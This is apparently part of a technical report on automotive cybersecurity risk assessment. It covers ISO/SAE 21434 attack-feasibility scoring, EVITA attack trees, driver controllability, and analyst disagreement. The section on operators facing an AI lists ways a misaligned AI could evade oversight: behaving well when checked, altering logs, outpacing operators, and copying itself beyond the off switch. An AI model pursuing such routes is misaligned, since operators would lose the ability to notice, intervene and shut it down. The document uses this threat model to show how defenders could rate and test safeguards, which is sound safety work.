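The points that Breier and Hou print match the Common Criteria table at every level the two share. ISO/SAE 21434 drops the steps for two weeks and for two, three, four and five months. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, also cites ISO/SAE 21434 and matches Breier and Hou on the other four factors and on the boundaries between ratings, but it gives far fewer points for time.

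| Time the attack takes | Common Criteria | ISO/SAE 21434 according to Breier and Hou | ISO/SAE 21434 according to Röttgermann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 week | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 month | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 months | 10 | 17 | 4 |
| 6 months | 17 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 years | 19 | 19 | 10 |

Röttgermann and colleagues cite Table I.7 as their source, whereas Breier and Hou cite Annex G. This difference may mean that the lower values come from a draft of the standard, but that is a guess. Breier and Hou's values are safer to use because they match ISO/IEC 18045, from which the method derives.

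### Scoring EVITA's attacks

EVITA's examples include a car that brakes by itself when another car warns of an emergency ahead. An attacker could exploit this to make cars brake for no reason. Henniger and colleagues score five attacks that could contribute to this. The last column uses the boundaries in ISO/SAE 21434.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
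|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward a brake message from elsewhere | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | High |
| Spoof GPS | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Access in-car interfaces | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 14 | Medium |
| Gain root access to the head unit | 10 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 21 | Low |
| Flash malicious firmware | 17 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 41 | Very low |

To forward a brake message, an attacker picks up a genuine warning in one place and transmits it in another. This takes up to a week (1 point), a proficient attacker (3 points) and specialised equipment (4 points). Public information and unlimited access add no points, so the total is 8.

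In GPS spoofing, the attacker sends the car valid but wrong position data. Only the time score differs, because spoofing takes up to a month instead of a week, and this raises the total from 8 to 11.

The head unit is the computer that runs the car's display, audio and navigation, and root access means full control of its operating system. Gaining it requires up to three months (10 points), a proficient attacker (3), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 21.

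Flashing malicious firmware means overwriting the permanent software of a control unit, here the chassis and safety controller or the sensors that observe the surroundings. The attack requires up to six months (17 points), an expert (6), information that the developer restricts to certain teams (7), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and bespoke equipment (7). The total is 41 points, well above the threshold for very low feasibility.

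The rating for root access to the head unit also depends heavily on the time scale. EVITA had a step for three months, worth 10 points. ISO/SAE 21434 has no such step, so three months falls into the class for up to six months and gets 17 points. The total becomes 28, and the rating drops from low to very low. With the values that Röttgermann and colleagues print, three months is worth 4 points, so the same attack scores 15 and is rated medium.

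### Why effort can stand in for probability

EVITA used the scores to indicate how likely an attack is to succeed. Henniger and colleagues cautiously assume that someone will attempt every attack that is possible and promises even a small benefit. Whether an attack succeeds then depends on the attacker's abilities and on how much the system can withstand. Far more people have the skills, time and equipment for an easy attack than for a hard one, so a lower score means a higher probability of success.

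This argument implies that fewer people can manage an attack scored at 21 points than one scored at 14, but not whether the number falls by half or by a factor of a hundred. EVITA's probability classes from 5 to 1 are therefore only ranks, unlike the exposure classes in ISO 26262, which rise by roughly a factor of ten from one class to the next.

The argument also depends on an attack staying as hard as it was for the first person to carry it out. The Common Criteria manual mentions tools that skilled people write and give away online, which others can use with little expertise. In an example from Breier and Hou, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip the check on a software update. The first attacker, an expert with specialised equipment, needs up to six months (17 points for time + 6 for expertise + 4 for equipment = 27, very low feasibility). A follower with the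 published procedure needs up to a week (1 + 6 + 4 = 11, high feasibility). Far more people can then carry out the attack, though the car has not changed. If developers can copy a capable AI system, an attack's difficulty may also be weaker evidence that few attackers could carry it out.

Smart-card evaluators score the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition, then add the two scores because both phases make up the complete attack, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). EVITA considered the two phases together, and ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate them. Breier and Hou recommend that carmakers rate a hardware attack by how feasible it is for someone repeating it, unless there is evidence that each new unit requires the research again. This seems the better default for cars, which stay on the road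 for well over a decade.

### Combining steps in an attack tree

Most attacks on a car take several steps and can follow several routes. EVITA arranged them in attack trees. The attacker's goal is at the top, the subgoals that could achieve it are below, and each branch ends at a step whose effort an engineer can estimate. If any one subgoal is enough, the branches form an OR and the goal gets the probability of the easiest branch, which is the highest. If the attacker needs all the subgoals, the branches form an AND and the goal gets the probability of the hardest step, which is the lowest.

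For unauthorised braking, the tree has three main branches. An attacker can fake a braking event nearby (probability 4), corrupt the chassis and safety controller (2), or corrupt the sensors that observe the surroundings (1). Any one of these is enough, so the whole attack takes the highest probability, 4.

The first branch's probability of 4 fits the AND rule, which takes the lowest probability among the steps an attacker must complete. The car is supposed to check a warning against its own position and sensors before it brakes, so an attacker who forwards a warning from elsewhere (probability 5) may also have to spoof GPS (probability 4).

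EVITA used the tree to set security priorities. Even with better protection for the controller, the rating at the top of the tree would stay at 4 as long as attackers could still fake a braking event. Henniger and colleagues therefore considered genuine position data and genuine wireless messages the most important security requirements for automatic braking.

### Testing the AND rule

Under the AND rule, only the hardest step affects the rating. Suppose an attacker needs both access to the in-car interfaces (14 points) and root access to the head unit (21 points). The rule assigns the pair a probability of 2, the class for 21 points.

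But the two steps are hard in different ways. Access to the interfaces requires an expert with restricted information. Root access requires up to three months and a moderate window of opportunity. An attacker who must do both needs all of this, so the whole path scores 10 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 27 points, which is probability 1 in EVITA and very low feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434.

A path with several equally hard steps is also harder than any one of them. Suppose a path has three steps, and each takes an expert a month with specialised equipment, public information and unlimited access. Each step scores 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 points, so the AND rule rates the whole path's feasibility as medium. But the same expert would need three months for all three steps. The path then scores 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 (low feasibility) on the Common Criteria's time scale, and 17 + 6 + 4 = 27 (very low) on the ISO/SAE 21434 scale.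 Adding the three steps' scores would give 42, which is too high because it counts the same expert and equipment three times.

The AND rule is exact only if anyone who can do the hardest step can also do all the others and has time for them. Otherwise it rates a chain of steps as easier than it is. That error is on the cautious side, but it means a carmaker's rating doesn't improve when it puts a second barrier behind an equally strong first one.

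The rule can also make an attack look too hard. The Common Criteria manual warns that one weakness may make another easier to exploit, so the combination should get a lower resistance rating than the separate scores suggest. An attacker who controls the head unit, for example, may find later steps easier than someone starting from outside the car.

Engineers can avoid most of these problems by scoring the whole attack path at once. They add up the time the steps take, use the highest expertise and knowledge that any step needs, and judge access and equipment for the whole path. Under the Common Criteria manual, evaluators take the higher level when an attack needs several kinds of expertise or knowledge, except where the level for multiple experts applies.

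The OR rule is less cautious. If a thousand people can take one route and a different thousand can take another, two thousand people can reach the goal, but the rating reflects only one of the groups. A goal with ten moderately difficult routes gets the same rating as a goal with only one such route.

### Comparing attack paths

ISO/SAE 21434 gives the same maximum as an example for combining complete attack paths. If φ(P) is the feasibility of path P, and a threat t can come about through any path in the set 𝒫(t), then

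φ(t) = max φ(P), over all paths P in 𝒫(t)

Engineers can rule out some paths without adding up any points. Breier and Hou describe the effort for a complete path as a list of five levels:

v(P) = (time, expertise, knowledge, window, equipment)

A path P′ dominates a path P if P′ can cause all the damage that P can, and every level in v(P′) is at or below the matching level in v(P). The second condition means that P′ requires no more of anything than P does.

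Suppose a control unit holds a secret key, and the carmaker has left open a debug port, a connection that engineers use during development. An attacker who follows a published method can read out the key through the port within a day, using standard tools. The attacker could instead work out the key from the chip's power consumption, but that takes up to a week and specialised equipment. Both attacks require the same expertise, knowledge and access. The debug port is therefore the easier route and determines the feasibility rating, so strengthening the chip against power measurements will not lower the risk until the carmaker has closed the port.

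The result holds for any scoring table in which more effort never raises feasibility, so it does not depend on the disputed points for elapsed time. However, many pairs of attack paths cannot be ranked this way. In EVITA's table, spoofing GPS takes longer than accessing the in-car interfaces but needs less expertise. Forwarding a brake message requires no more than spoofing GPS on any factor, but neither dominates the other because the two attacks do different things.

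Breier and Hou call dominance remediable if the carmaker can remove the easier path, as with the open port. Engineers then have to reassess the harder path, which may have become the easiest one left. Dominance is inherent if the carmaker cannot remove the easier path. For example, an attacker might disrupt a control unit's power supply to make it restart repeatedly. An attacker with access to the same part of the CAN bus could more easily stop the unit communicating by flooding the bus with high-priority messages. The CAN protocol itself allows this, so protecting the power supply would not make it any harder to cut off the unit's communication.

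### From feasibility to a risk value

To turn its ratings into a level of risk, EVITA used a grid of severity classes from 1 to 4 and probability classes from 5 to 1. For privacy, financial and operational harm, the grid is equivalent to a simple formula:

risk level = severity + probability − 3, with a minimum of 0

Faking a braking event has an operational severity of 3 and a probability of 4, which gives a risk level of 4. For safety harms, EVITA also considered controllability.

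ISO/SAE 21434 has an example matrix that combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the entries Breier and Hou report, the value for a major impact rises from 1 at very low feasibility to 4 at high feasibility. At very low feasibility, a moderate impact also gets a 1 and a severe impact gets a 2. An attack that could kill people therefore gets only a 2 if engineers give its easiest path 25 points or more, which counts as very low feasibility. If that score is a few points too high, the carmaker may accept a risk that it should have reduced.

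### Two quicker methods

The other two methods in Annex G need fewer judgements. One looks only at where the attacker has to be, which security engineers call the attack vector. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security staff in many industries use to grade software flaws. Its exploitability score is

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and U for whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. Each metric has a fixed set of weights, and easier conditions have higher weights. The method then converts E into one of the four feasibility ratings, with 1.05 or less counting as very low. Breier and Hou calculated the highest possible E for each vector from version 3.1 of CVSS:

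| Attack vector | Feasibility by the attack-vector method | Highest possible E under CVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Network | High | 3.89 |
| Adjacent network | Medium | 2.84 |
| Local | Low | 2.52 |
| Physical | Very low | 0.91 |

Both methods rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as very low, however easy the attack is. In CVSS, this is because a physical vector has a weight of 0.20, which keeps E below 1.05 even if all the other conditions are as easy as possible. Reading a key shared by a whole fleet through an open debug port therefore gets the same rating as extracting a key from a specially tested secure chip. The points method gives the open-port attack 3 to 13 points, depending on the attacker, and any score in that range means high feasibility.

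The quick methods are useful early in design, when engineers may know only how an attacker could connect to the car. They are a poor basis for dismissing a physical attack, because the attacker may need only one car to obtain a key that works on all the others.

Annex G is a set of recommendations, and companies also use other methods. One is HEAVENS, developed in Sweden, which scores four of the five factors and leaves out elapsed time as less important. Röttgermann and colleagues compared its ratings with those from the points method for all 256 combinations of the four factors. The two methods agreed in 189 cases. HEAVENS rated feasibility higher in 55 cases and lower in 12, always by one level.

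This is weaker support for HEAVENS than it appears. Röttgermann and colleagues filled in the missing factor, elapsed time, by setting it at half the total of the other four, so time could not vary independently in the version of the points method they compared with HEAVENS. The comparison therefore could not include an attack that takes a beginner with ordinary tools a year, which is the kind HEAVENS would rate least accurately.

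### Assurance levels and target ratings

The feasibility rating describes an attack path. Carmakers also have to decide how carefully to develop the defences. ISO 26262 uses the ASIL for this, and Annex E of ISO/SAE 21434 has a similar grade, the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), which runs from CAL1 to CAL4. Engineers assign a CAL to each cybersecurity goal, and that goal's detailed requirements inherit it. A control unit that must meet several requirements follows the highest CAL among them.

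The example in Annex E derives the CAL from the impact and the attack vector, not the points. An attack that needs physical access gets the lowest CAL available for its impact, which is CAL1 if the impact is moderate or major and CAL2 if it is severe. An easy physical attack can therefore get too little testing as well as too low a risk value. Breier and Hou propose a separate check for hardware attacks, and this check can require tests even when the CAL is low.

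ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a supplementary document, is meant to give more detailed guidance on cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs). GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes a draft that reduces the four levels to three, called Basic, Intermediate and Advanced. A higher level can mean more activities, greater depth, more formal methods or more independent reviewers. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) describes proposed rules for independence that resemble those for accidents. An assessor would have to come from a different team at CAL2, as at ASIL C, and from outside the responsible department's management at CAL3, as at ASIL D.

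The same document introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating that an attack path should have after the carmaker has added its defences. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) presents it as a way for a carmaker to tell a supplier how strong a defence has to be. The target sets how much effort an attack on the finished work should take, while the supplier's thoroughness is set separately by the CAL. In the draft, the target appears in an annex for information only.

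The document does not seem to have been published in final form. Work on it began in November 2022, and Wooderson expected publication in the first quarter of 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a draft, *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), with an edition date of July 2026. Breier and Hou describe it as "under publication". The points table may also change, since Krzeszewski (2025) reported early work towards a second edition of ISO/SAE 21434.

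Because points for time are assigned by class, a defence can meet a target rating while adding little to the attacker's work. Suppose a carmaker asks a supplier to reduce the feasibility of GPS spoofing from high, at 11 points, to low, which starts at 20. If the supplier's defence extends the attacker's work from four weeks to five, the points for time rise from 4 (up to one month) to 17 (up to six months). The total becomes 24, which meets the target, although the attacker needs only one more week.

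## What becomes of controllability

The points for attack potential measure the work an attacker does until the attack succeeds. Someone may still avoid the harm after that, for example by steering onto the hard shoulder when the brakes fail, and ISO 26262 rates the chance of doing so as controllability. Feasibility can replace exposure when an attacker chooses the moment, but it only partly replaces controllability, because it reflects the driver's loss of control only when the attacker has to do extra work to cause it.

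### Controllability in EVITA

EVITA's engineers rated controllability alongside attack probability, though only for harm to people. They borrowed the idea from a draft of ISO 26262 and from safety guidelines by MISRA, a British motor-industry body. Ruddle and colleagues call it an additional probability parameter, which represents the driver's potential to influence how bad the outcome is. It has four classes:

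| Class | Can a person avoid the accident? |
|---|---|
| C1 | Normally yes, with a normal response |
| C2 | With difficulty, but usually yes, with a sensible response |
| C3 | Very difficult, though an experienced person may keep some control in favourable circumstances |
| C4 | No response can influence the situation |

ISO 26262 attaches percentages of people to its classes and EVITA does not. EVITA's risk table for safety has 80 entries, one for each combination of severity (1 to 4), attack probability (1 to 5) and controllability. All 80 follow one rule:

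risk level = severity + probability + controllability − 4, with a minimum of 0

Anything above 7 appears as "7+", the mark for a risk that is unlikely to be acceptable. Because the rule simply adds severity and controllability, the whole table fits into seven rows:

| Severity + controllability | P = 1 | P = 2 | P = 3 | P = 4 | P = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
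| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7+ |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7+ | 7+ |

One class of controllability therefore counts as much as one class of attack probability. An attack that takes 9 points or fewer but that drivers can normally cope with (P = 5, C1) gets the same risk level as an equally severe attack that takes 20 to 24 points but that drivers can do nothing about (P = 2, C4). This equivalence is a convention, since neither scale has steps of known size.

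Henniger and colleagues rate unauthorized active braking, in which an attacker makes a car brake for no reason, at C2 with a safety severity of 2. They may have chosen C2 because, in their description of the braking function, the car only begins to brake before the driver responds, and the driver must always be able to control it. Faking a nearby braking event has a probability of 4, so its safety risk is 2 + 4 + 2 − 4 = 4. The risk is 2 for corrupting the chassis and safety controller (probability 2) and 1 for corrupting the sensors (probability 1).

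Ruddle and colleagues, working on the same project, gave the same attack a safety severity of 4 and a controllability of C3, which raises the risk of a faked braking event from 4 to 7. Both documents have the same attack probability for all three branches, but their ratings differ by two classes for severity and one for controllability.

EVITA's engineers estimated controllability once, for the goal at the top of the attack tree, so every route to that goal gets the same class. But an attacker who fakes a warning from another car can only trigger the braking, while one who has corrupted the controller may also be able to keep the driver from ending it. If corrupting the controller were rated C4 instead of C2, its risk would be 2 + 2 + 4 − 4 = 4, the same as for the faked warning. A carmaker that protected only the wireless link, because it was rated the riskiest route, would then have left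 an equal risk in place.

The engineers also did not always use the separate controllability scale. One attack in the 2009 report disables automatic braking. Ruddle and colleagues gave it a safety severity of 0 because they assumed that drivers would brake by hand. Jamming the radio link takes only 8 points, so the probability is 5. If the engineers had instead rated the crash that follows when a driver fails to brake (severity 3) and added that drivers normally do brake (C1), the safety risk would have been 3 + 5 + 1 − 4 = 5. With a severity of 0, the only risk left is an operational risk of 4, for damage to the maker's reputation. Both ratings rest on the same assumption about drivers, which may be too optimistic for those who have come to rely on the automatic system.

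### SAHARA and ISO/SAE 21434

*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) combines the accident analysis of ISO 26262 with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of threat types such as spoofing and tampering. Engineers rate the resources and know-how a threat requires and how critical it is, to help decide how many countermeasures it needs. None of these ratings concerns the driver. *SAHARA* also carries security threats into the safety analysis, where an engineer rates controllability as for any other hazard. But that rating still describes how well a driver can handle a fault. If an attacker who cuts the brakes also disables the steering assistance, the driver will have less control than the rating indicates.

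ISO/SAE 21434 does not rate controllability separately, so controllability could enter only through the impact rating. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, engineers must derive the safety impact from ISO 26262-3:2018. That volume defines both severity and controllability, so the requirement, as they describe it, leaves open whether controllability counts. The worked example in Annex H suggests that only severity does. Bühl's *Asset Identification and Impact Rating* reports that the example rates a front collision as severe and marks it S3. Neither the requirement nor the example forbids a carmaker from lowering an impact rating because drivers usually cope, but neither explicitly permits it.

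In practice, controllability can enter through the wording of the damage scenario. An engineer who writes "the car hits the vehicle in front" assumes that the driver has already failed. If the engineer instead writes "the driver has to brake without assistance", assuming that the driver succeeds, they could rate the impact negligible, much as EVITA did with automatic braking. Bühl points out that in the standard's example risk matrix, a negligible impact has the same risk value at all four feasibility levels. An optimistic assumption about drivers can therefore keep the risk value the same however easy the attack is.

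Such an assumption is hard to spot in an impact rating. Bühl, who works for a company that sells TARA software, considers impact rating the most subjective step of the method. People who disagree about feasibility can compare their ratings for time, expertise and the other factors to find where they differ, but impact has no such breakdown. The standard offers a partial remedy. As Breier and Hou describe it, a carmaker that accepts a risk on the basis of an assumption records the reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it can then monitor. "Drivers will brake by hand" could be such a claim, and accident reports could contradict it.

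Laitinen (2019), presenting work from the European automated-driving project L3Pilot, proposed putting controllability back into the TARA by modifying the attack's impact factor. The driver and the automated system would share controllability in proportions that depend on the level of automation. Shinde and colleagues want a similar extension of ISO 26262 itself, to cover the system's own fallback and how predictable the vehicle is to others. According to Shah and Ibarra's *Controllability and Driving Automation*, when a car has no human to intervene, an analyst working under the present wording can either treat every hazardous event as uncontrollable or depart from the standard.

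Treating the event as uncontrollable is probably excessive for a random fault, because an independent backup computer can still stop the car. It is less excessive for an attack, because the attacker can also target a software fallback. If the fallback shares a network or an update system with the part it backs up, the attacker may already have most of the access needed to compromise it.

### Noticing, acting and having an effect

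It helps to break controllability into the things that have to go right. Let n be the share of people who notice the problem in time, a the share of those who can still do something, and w the share of those whose action works. Then

share who avoid harm = n × a × w

With n = 0.95, a = 0.98 and w = 0.97, the product is just over 0.90, which is barely C2 in ISO 26262. If an attacker reduces w to 0.2, about 19 percent avoid harm. The product is zero if any factor is zero, so an attacker who wants an uncontrollable car needs to defeat only the easiest of the three.

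| Part | How an attacker could remove it | What may still limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing (n) | Suppress warnings, show false readings, keep each change too small or brief to attract attention | The driver feels the car swerve or sees the road ahead |
| Being able to act (a) | Disable the electric parking brake or steering assistance, jam the doors, strike when there is no room | A mechanical handbrake, a free lane, a few spare seconds |
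| Having an effect (w) | Override the pedals, take over the backup system, infect it again after a restart | A hydraulic link from pedal to brakes, or other drivers who make way |

If removing control takes an additional attack step, engineers can add that step to the attack path and score it, so the feasibility rating accounts for controllability. Suppose making a car brake for no reason takes an attacker 11 points of effort, EVITA's score for GPS spoofing. The driver can often recover by accelerating again. To prevent that, the attacker also has to disable the engine's control unit. Ruddle and colleagues score disabling a control unit at 21 points (10 for up to three months, 3 for a proficient attacker, 3 for restricted knowledge, 1 for easy access and 4 for specialised equipment). One attacker doing both needs about four months, which raises the time score from 10 to 17, so the whole path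 scores 17 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 28.

The carmaker should then record two damage scenarios. Braking that the driver can correct has a major impact and high feasibility, which gives a risk value of 4 in the standard's example matrix. Braking that the driver cannot correct has a severe impact and very low feasibility, which gives 2. Combining the severe impact with the high feasibility would give 5, the top value, for an attack nobody can carry out that easily. If the carmaker leaves out the second scenario, it has no reason to check how well the engine's control unit is protected.

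The feasibility rating leaves out the items in the right-hand column. A hydraulic link between pedal and brakes may save the driver's life, but it adds no points because it does not make a forged message any harder to send. Two cars with equally exposed networks get the same feasibility rating even if only one has a cable-operated handbrake. The handbrake affects the risk value only if the impact rating reflects it.

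Some ways of removing the driver's control also take the attacker almost no extra effort. For example, planted software can wait for a short gap to the car ahead, leaving the driver no time to act. The feasibility score stays the same while a falls, so neither that score nor a controllability class for the average driver reflects the change. An engineer has to rate the impact as if the attack came at the worst moment.

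Help after a crash raises the same problem. EVITA sets the safety severity of attacks on the automatic emergency call to 0, even though it acknowledges that a delayed call might worsen some casualties' injuries. It estimates that jamming the GPS signal that tells rescuers where to go takes 4 points, which makes it one of the easiest attacks in the report.

### How people respond under attack

Experiments on how drivers respond to cyberattacks are scarce, and some don't include a human. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) tested attacks on OpenPilot, a driver assistance program, in a simulator. A car at 60 mph approached another from 50, 70 or 100 metres behind. The car in front drove at a steady 35 or 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35, or sped up from 35 to 50.

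The driver was also a program, which reacted when the assistance system raised an alarm or when an anomaly lasted at least one second. Anomalies included hard braking, unexpected acceleration or steering, and exceeding the set speed by more than 10 percent. According to the study, drivers typically respond to sudden unintended acceleration by braking hard within 1.5 seconds. If a driver takes one second to notice and another 1.5 seconds to brake, a car at 60 mph covers about 67 metres before braking begins.

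These thresholds are assumptions about people, and the simulation cannot confirm them. They do show how an attacker could defeat the first factor, n. A car held at 65 mph would never trigger the speed check. A burst of steering that ends after 0.9 seconds would not trigger the steering check, though the car travels 24 metres in that time. To stay below the thresholds, an attacker needs no further access to the car, only knowledge of what drivers notice, which anyone can read about.

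*Safety vs. Security* (2019) recruited 30 pilots with current or recent qualifications on the Airbus A320 and attacked their instruments in a flight simulator. Each pilot flew the same route four times, in the same weather and traffic, at a cruising height of 12,000 feet. The first run was for getting used to the controls. An experimenter helped fly the aircraft but gave no advice on decisions.

A driving study of that size would provide little evidence about the ISO 26262 classes. Suppose all 30 drivers avoided a crash. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, about 4 percent of such studies would still have no failures, so the result would barely support C2. To support C1, where at least 99 percent of drivers avoid harm, with the same level of confidence, the researchers would need 299 drivers and no failures. Drivers also vary more than pilots, whose training gives them similar skills,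 and people who volunteer for a study of attacks are likely to be more alert than someone driving home from work.

The best-known case on the road is a demonstration with one driver. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile data connection while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, drove it at about 70 mph near St. Louis. They turned up the radio, which he could not switch off, and sprayed the windscreen with washer fluid. Then they cut the transmission. The engine revved when Greenberg pressed the accelerator, but the car slowed to a crawl on an overpass with no hard shoulder while a lorry came up behind him. He got the car down an exit ramp and restored the transmission by switching the ignition off and on. Later, in an empty lot, the researchers disabled the brakes at low speed and the Jeep slid into a ditch. Fiat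 Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

Greenberg noticed the problem at once, so n was intact, though it helped that he had agreed to the attack and had been told not to panic. The overpass took away most of his room to act, with no extra work by the attackers. Disabling the accelerator was the attack itself, so a feasibility score for the path already includes it. The attackers had left him able to restart the car, which a feasibility score would not have shown. Attackers may later find ways to remove such remaining control. In 2016 Miller and Valasek, this time with a laptop plugged into the car, bypassed safeguards that had restricted some of their commands to low speed. They first disabled the control unit whose genuine messages contradicted theirs, an extra step that engineers can score.

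### When operators face an AI

If the opponent is a misaligned AI, its operators take the driver's place. They have to notice that something is wrong (n) and have the time and authority to intervene (a), and the intervention has to work (w). An AI system could reduce n by behaving well whenever it expects a check or by altering the logs that operators read, a by acting faster than they can respond, and w by copying itself to a machine that the off switch does not reach. If any of these steps takes access or skill that the system lacks, developers can score it as part of the attack path, as with the engine's control unit. Logs on a separate machine, credentials that the system cannot renew and a power supply it cannot influence are more like the cable handbrake because they limit the harm after an attack has succeeded. Developers would have to rate these safeguards separately from feasibility.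 They would also have to test them with the AI working against the operators, because a drill with an ordinary malfunction measures n, a and w only for accidental faults.

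## How reliable and accurate the ratings are

A carmaker that rates attacks by feasibility allocates much of its security budget according to those ratings. This is reasonable only if different engineers give the same attack roughly the same rating, and if the rating matches the effort the attack takes. Most of the published evidence on these two points consists of worked examples and complaints from practitioners, and measurements are rare.

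### One attack, four ratings

Breier and Hou scored four physical attacks on control units that have no special protection against such attacks, both for a first attacker and for followers who repeat a published method. The difficulty for a follower depends on whose car it is. Owners, and anyone who buys a spare unit, can work on the hardware for as long as they like. A workshop has the car for hours or days. A stranger may get minutes or hours with a parked car, and would have to remove the unit and put it back unnoticed.

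| Attack | First attacker, own unit | Follower, own car or spare unit | Follower in a workshop | Follower with a stranger's car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the memory through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Disturb the supply voltage so that the chip skips an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Work out a key from power consumption | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
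| Use an electromagnetic pulse so that the chip skips a check on its software | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The attack-vector and CVSS methods would rate all 16 entries very low, as they do every physical attack. The points method doesn't, but it can put the electromagnetic pulse in any of the four classes, depending on the elapsed time and the window of opportunity. A published method takes 16 points off the elapsed time, and the window of opportunity adds 0, 4 or 10 points for a follower. Because the medium class covers only six points and the low class five, a change in either factor can move the attack by more than one class. If the attack could kill, its risk value in the standard's example matrix would be 5, 4, 3 or 2, depending on its class.

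Some of this spread is correct, because an attack is easier for an owner with the car in the garage than for a stranger in a car park. However, ISO/SAE 21434 does not settle whose effort the engineer should score, so two engineers can agree on every technical fact and still rate the same attack differently, one as very low and the other as high. The rule that the easiest path sets the rating helps if the owner, the workshop and the stranger can all cause the same harm. But engineers may leave the owner out, because the standard rates harm to road users and people seldom attack themselves. Breier and Hou point out that an owner who defeats a speed limiter or a safety monitor also endangers others.

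The disputed points for elapsed time also affect the ratings. The first attacker's 27 points, which make the rating very low, include 17 for work lasting up to six months, the value that *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) also gives. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 10 points for the same period, which would make the total 20 and the rating low. The scale in Röttgermann and colleagues gives 4, which would make the total 14 and the rating medium. Engineers who copied the table from different publications could therefore give the same attack three different ratings even if they agreed about the attack itself. A company can avoid this internally by using one table, but a supplier that uses another may misread its ratings.

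### Disagreement between analysts

Industry complaints began soon after the standard appeared. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) described their first months of applying it at a company that supplies carmakers directly. They saw limits to how realistic and consistent the feasibility ratings could be. According to Breier and Hou's summary, they found that results were inconsistent and often unrealistic and that analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently, and they proposed modified scales.

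One likely reason is that the window of opportunity can be read in two ways. Under the Common Criteria manual, the rating depends on the access an attack needs, while Breier and Hou's attacker profiles start from the access an attacker can get. Suppose a stranger repeats the electromagnetic attack and needs one car for three hours. Under the manual's definition, that is easy access, worth 1 point, for a total of 12, or high feasibility. If the engineer instead rates how readily a stranger can get three undisturbed hours with someone else's control unit, access is difficult, worth 10 points, for a total of 21, or low feasibility.

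Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *WOLVES*, used simulation to estimate the available access, because such estimates usually rely on expert opinion and data on past incidents are hard to get. Their case study estimates the probability of a successful attack for one attacker and one target connected by Bluetooth, in two scenarios on different British motorway roads. A rough calculation shows how traffic affects access. If a connection works up to 50 metres, two cars that pass on opposite carriageways at a combined 220 km/h are in range for about 1.6 seconds. A car that overtakes the target at a difference of 5 km/h is in range for 72 seconds, and a car that follows it can stay in range for the whole journey. An attack that needs a minute of contact is therefore feasible only if the attacker overtakes or follows the target. A simulation can estimate these durations, but it covers only one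 of the five factors, and someone still has to judge how determined the attacker is to stay close.

None of this shows how much analysts would differ if they rated the same attack independently. Breier and Hou did not measure this for their own method and leave it to future work. The closest measurement is for CVSS. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated certain metrics inconsistently, even for widespread types of software flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68 percent gave vulnerabilities different severity ratings than they had in the main study. Those ratings include impact as well as ease of attack, so the figure does not apply directly to the points method. But users of the points method have to judge months of work and levels of secrecy, which is no easier, so they probably don't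 agree much more.

A disagreement of one class can change what a carmaker does. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the ratings of 101 threat scenarios for one car's internal network. Each cell below gives the number of scenarios, with the risk value in brackets. No scenario had a negligible impact.

| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact |
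|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 (5) | 14 (4) | 2 (3) |
| Medium | 4 (4) | 6 (3) | 17 (2) |
| Low | 9 (3) | 6 (2) | 1 (2) |
| Very low | 7 (2) | 9 (1) | 24 (1) |

Breier and Hou describe a risk value of 3 as a common threshold for reducing a risk, and 37 of the 101 scenarios reach it. If the engineers had rated feasibility one class lower throughout, 17 of these would have fallen below the threshold. If they had rated it one class higher, 30 of the other 64 would have reached it. Real errors would not all go in one direction, but a one-class error could change the decision in nearly half of the scenarios.

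Yang and colleagues attribute inconsistent analyses to cognitive bias, subjective assumptions and inattention to the details of components. To address this, they propose DefenseWeaver, a program that uses language models to build the attack tree, score each step on the five factors and calculate the risk value. The program gives the scoring model similar past cases from a library that includes about 5,000 step ratings by experts. This may well make ratings more consistent, but it also passes on the experts' habitual errors.

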